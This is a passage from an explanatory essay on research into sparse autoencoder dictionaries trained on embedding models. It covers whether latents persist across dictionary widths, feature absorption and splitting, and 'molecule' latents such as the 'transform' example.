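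The control compared the principal components of each set, the perpendicular directions along which its vectors vary most. At most 15% of these matched between sets, and the median was 1%. The principal components came from the same data as the SAEs and rarely matched, so similar data alone doesn't explain the overlap between SAEs. But principal components are a weak baseline, because they can change completely when two directions have nearly equal variance, and nobody proposes them as a network's features.

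Eight of the ten pairs of training sets share some texts, which probably raises the 26–59% agreement. The researchers also didn't test a new seed at this width, 16,384 latents. The match rate between seeds was 87.0% at 4,096 latents and 54.5% at 32,768, so it is probably in between at 16,384. If so, the pairs near 59% may differ little more than two seeds would, while those near 26% differ considerably more.

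Latents that were common in both sets were much more likely to have a match, as the theory predicts. The theory also implies that a wide enough Qwen dictionary trained on web text would recover the missing refusal latent.

### A parent latent that disappears and returns

When one feature implies another, as "Labrador" implies "dog", the basic theorem doesn't apply, because the specific feature never occurs without the general one. Peng and colleagues prove a second version for families with one parent feature and two children. A wide enough dictionary has a latent that fires with the parent and another for each child. The theorem guarantees when these latents fire but not where they point, for a reason that a little arithmetic shows:

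3 × dog + 2 × Labrador = 4 × dog + 2 × (Labrador − 0.5 × dog)

Both sides give the same activation with the same two latents active, but the second latent has a different direction.

The result doesn't contradict *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, which shows that an optimal dictionary can't keep separate latents for dogs and Labradors when trained with an L1 penalty. The proof depends on that penalty. TopK doesn't penalize activation strength, so merging the two latents brings no benefit as long as k is large enough for both to be active.

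The researchers tested the prediction on three sets of labelled texts: 200,000 English words grouped by their first letter and first two letters, 69,182 cities grouped by country and continent, and the names of 123,495 species grouped at six levels from kingdom to genus. For each group, they chose the single latent that best identified it on half the data and computed that latent's F1 on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average F1 was highest at one of the two largest widths.

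For the continent result, the embedding models received each city's name inside a question about the city's continent. Without the question, no dictionary of any width had a latent that reliably detected the continent.

The latent for words beginning with "a" in the Gemini dictionaries is an in-between case. For each beginning, the table gives the share of words on which this latent fired.

| Width | k | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
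|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired instead of the general latent in most of its cases, which is ordinary feature absorption. At 131,072 latents, the general latent fired on nearly all of those cases again, alongside a latent for each pair of letters. Peng and colleagues call this mesoscale feature splitting because it occurs only at intermediate widths.

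The dip disappeared when the narrower dictionaries also had k = 128. This suggests that the holes came mainly from allowing too few active latents, and that the general latent returned at large widths largely because k had risen. The result weakens the case against wide dictionaries, since their absorption may often be caused by their L0. It also suggests that k = 32 was too low for the narrow dictionaries, even though they had more persistent latents.

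Another sign that k may have been too low is that fewer latents in Gemini persisted by firing than by direction (59.7% against 72.6% at 4,096 latents). In the simulated hierarchies, more latents persisted by firing, as you would expect if only the firing is determined. More than 90% persisted by firing at every width, while 61.5% persisted by direction at a width of 128, for example. A k far below the true value particularly reduced persistence by firing in the simulations. This is only a hint, because the shortlist of candidates could also have lowered the 59.7% figure.

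In the widest Gemini dictionary, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent–child pairs, in which a general latent fires together with a more specific one. One chain of pairs runs from "Food" to "Potatoes" to "Hash browns". They counted a pair only if the parent fired on at least about 70% of the inputs that activated the child.

### The "transform" latent

Peng and colleagues call a latent a "molecule" if its direction combines several features. Their simplest example is a family with the features "pet", "cat" and "dog", where every input contains "pet" and one of the other two. If the directions are perpendicular and every strength is 1, the best dictionary depends on how many latents the family gets.

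| Latents for the family | Directions | Active per input | Error | Does one latent fire on all pets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "pet" with some "cat" and some "dog" | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 2 | "pet" + "cat", and "pet" + "dog" | 1 | 0 | No |
| 3 | "pet", "cat" and "dog" | 2 | 0 | Yes |

This reproduces the loss and return of the "a" latent. But going from two latents to three doesn't reduce the error in this example, so training doesn't favor the change. It does so only when the strengths vary separately. If the strengths of "pet" and "cat" are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, one combined latent leaves an eighth of the activation's squared length unexplained on average, while two separate latents leave none. Whether molecules eventually break up therefore depends on how independently a network's features vary, which the experiments don't measure directly.

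For a real example, they took a latent from the Gemini dictionary with 4,096 latents. It fires on mentions of transforming something, but also on questions about the Transformers films and on texts about electrical transformers. They rebuilt its direction as a weighted sum of directions from the dictionary with 131,072 latents. The five largest positive weights were:

| Latent in the widest dictionary | Weight |
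|---|---|
| The word "transform" and related words | 0.68 |
| The Transformers franchise | 0.20 |
| Change in general | 0.17 |
| Electrical transformers | 0.16 |
| Combining mathematical transformations | 0.06 |

The full sum has 17 terms and accounts for about 95% of the direction's squared length. If the 131,072 directions were random, 17 of them would account for only about an eighth of another random direction's squared length, so the relationship between the two dictionaries isn't just a result of having so many directions to choose from.

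The parts also help explain when the narrow latent fires. On a question about which robots in the franchise are stronger, the narrow latent and the wide dictionary's franchise latent both fire, but the latent for the word "transform" does not. The correspondence is incomplete, because many texts that activate the general "change" latent don't activate the narrow one.

The calculation can't show which dictionary contains the true units. It treats the widest dictionary's latents as stand-ins for the features, so each counts as a single unit by definition. The meta-SAE for GPT-2 did the reverse and rebuilt a wide dictionary's latents from a smaller set of directions, so "Einstein" came out as the compound. Supporting the molecule model requires evidence that the wide dictionary's latents are simpler in some other way. The readable texts for the five parts are such evidence, although the researchers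 chose the texts by hand.

They also compared the directions of the latents for the "a" prefixes. The median cosine between them fell from 0.144 in the dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the widest, as one would expect if the latents had stopped sharing an "a" component. But k also doubled between the two, from 64 to 128, so we can't attribute the fall to width alone. On the same reasoning, Peng and colleagues predict that Anthropic's largest dictionaries have too low an L0. In one of them, the Golden Gate Bridge latent lies close to latents for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco. They take these latents to be molecules with a shared part. But a network could also store related places in similar directions, and then raising the L0 would not separate them.

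### Beyond embedding models

A search system compares embeddings with one another, and no later layer computes anything from them. The residual stream of a text generator also carries intermediate results that later layers use, and each of its vectors belongs to one token in a text. A fixed list of topics and properties may therefore suit embeddings better than residual streams. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as the natural next test. Leask and colleagues' eight GPT-2 dictionaries would be a convenient place to start, although they were trained with an L1 penalty and the theory assumes a fixed k.

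Comparing the two embedding models gives a more independent check than comparing widths, because the networks are different. In the widest dictionaries, about 11,000 latents, only about 8% of each dictionary, had a partner in the other model with a correlation of at least 0.7. About 27,000 had one with a correlation of at least 0.5. For example, the correlation was 0.65 for a pair of latents for trade tariffs and 0.58 for a pair for half-angle identities in trigonometry. An earlier version of the paper, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, listed such sharing as a separate prediction. This sharing is good evidence that some latents don't depend on one network's peculiarities, but it could also reflect what is common in the texts that both models embedded.

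The theory is also compatible with concepts that form curves, which have been raised as an objection to it. Peng and colleagues used only the strengths of 12 latents related to months and recovered much the same shape for the 366 days of the year as they found in the raw embeddings. A curve can therefore arise from the way separate features fire together, but the 12 latents could equally be segments into which the SAE divided a curve that the network stores as a whole.

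Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the paper since it appeared in October 2026. Cammarata's argument for studying neurons, from the same month, is an objection to using SAEs at all and doesn't explain why so many latents reappear at different widths.

### What a defender of grain can still say

A wider dictionary contains nearly the same directions as about 70% of the latents in a medium-sized one, and adds others. This counts against the idea that each width divides the activations in its own way. The narrower dictionary is like a map that shows only the large towns. It is accurate about what it includes, and someone with the more detailed map could predict it. It is reasonable to prefer the narrower dictionary because it is shorter and quicker to read, but it isn't a different way of dividing the activations.

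For the other 30%, the defender has to find a question we can answer better with the narrow latents. This is difficult for the "transform" latent, which combines a film series with electrical equipment. It is easier for the "pet" latent with a little "cat" and "dog" mixed in, because it fires on every pet and is a fair summary of them. But a wider dictionary with a suitable k would also have a clean "pet" latent.

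The defender has a stronger case for rare features. In both models, fewer than half of the latents in the 32,768-latent dictionary persisted, even though there were only two wider dictionaries to match. The experiments also don't show that the latents of the widest dictionary would persist if the width doubled again. There may be a fixed set of common features and no single correct way to divide the rest. Even if one dictionary contained every level from "Food" down to "Hash browns", its users would still have to choose the level at which to describe a text. The width set for training would no longer determine that level, and different users could choose different levels from the same dictionary.
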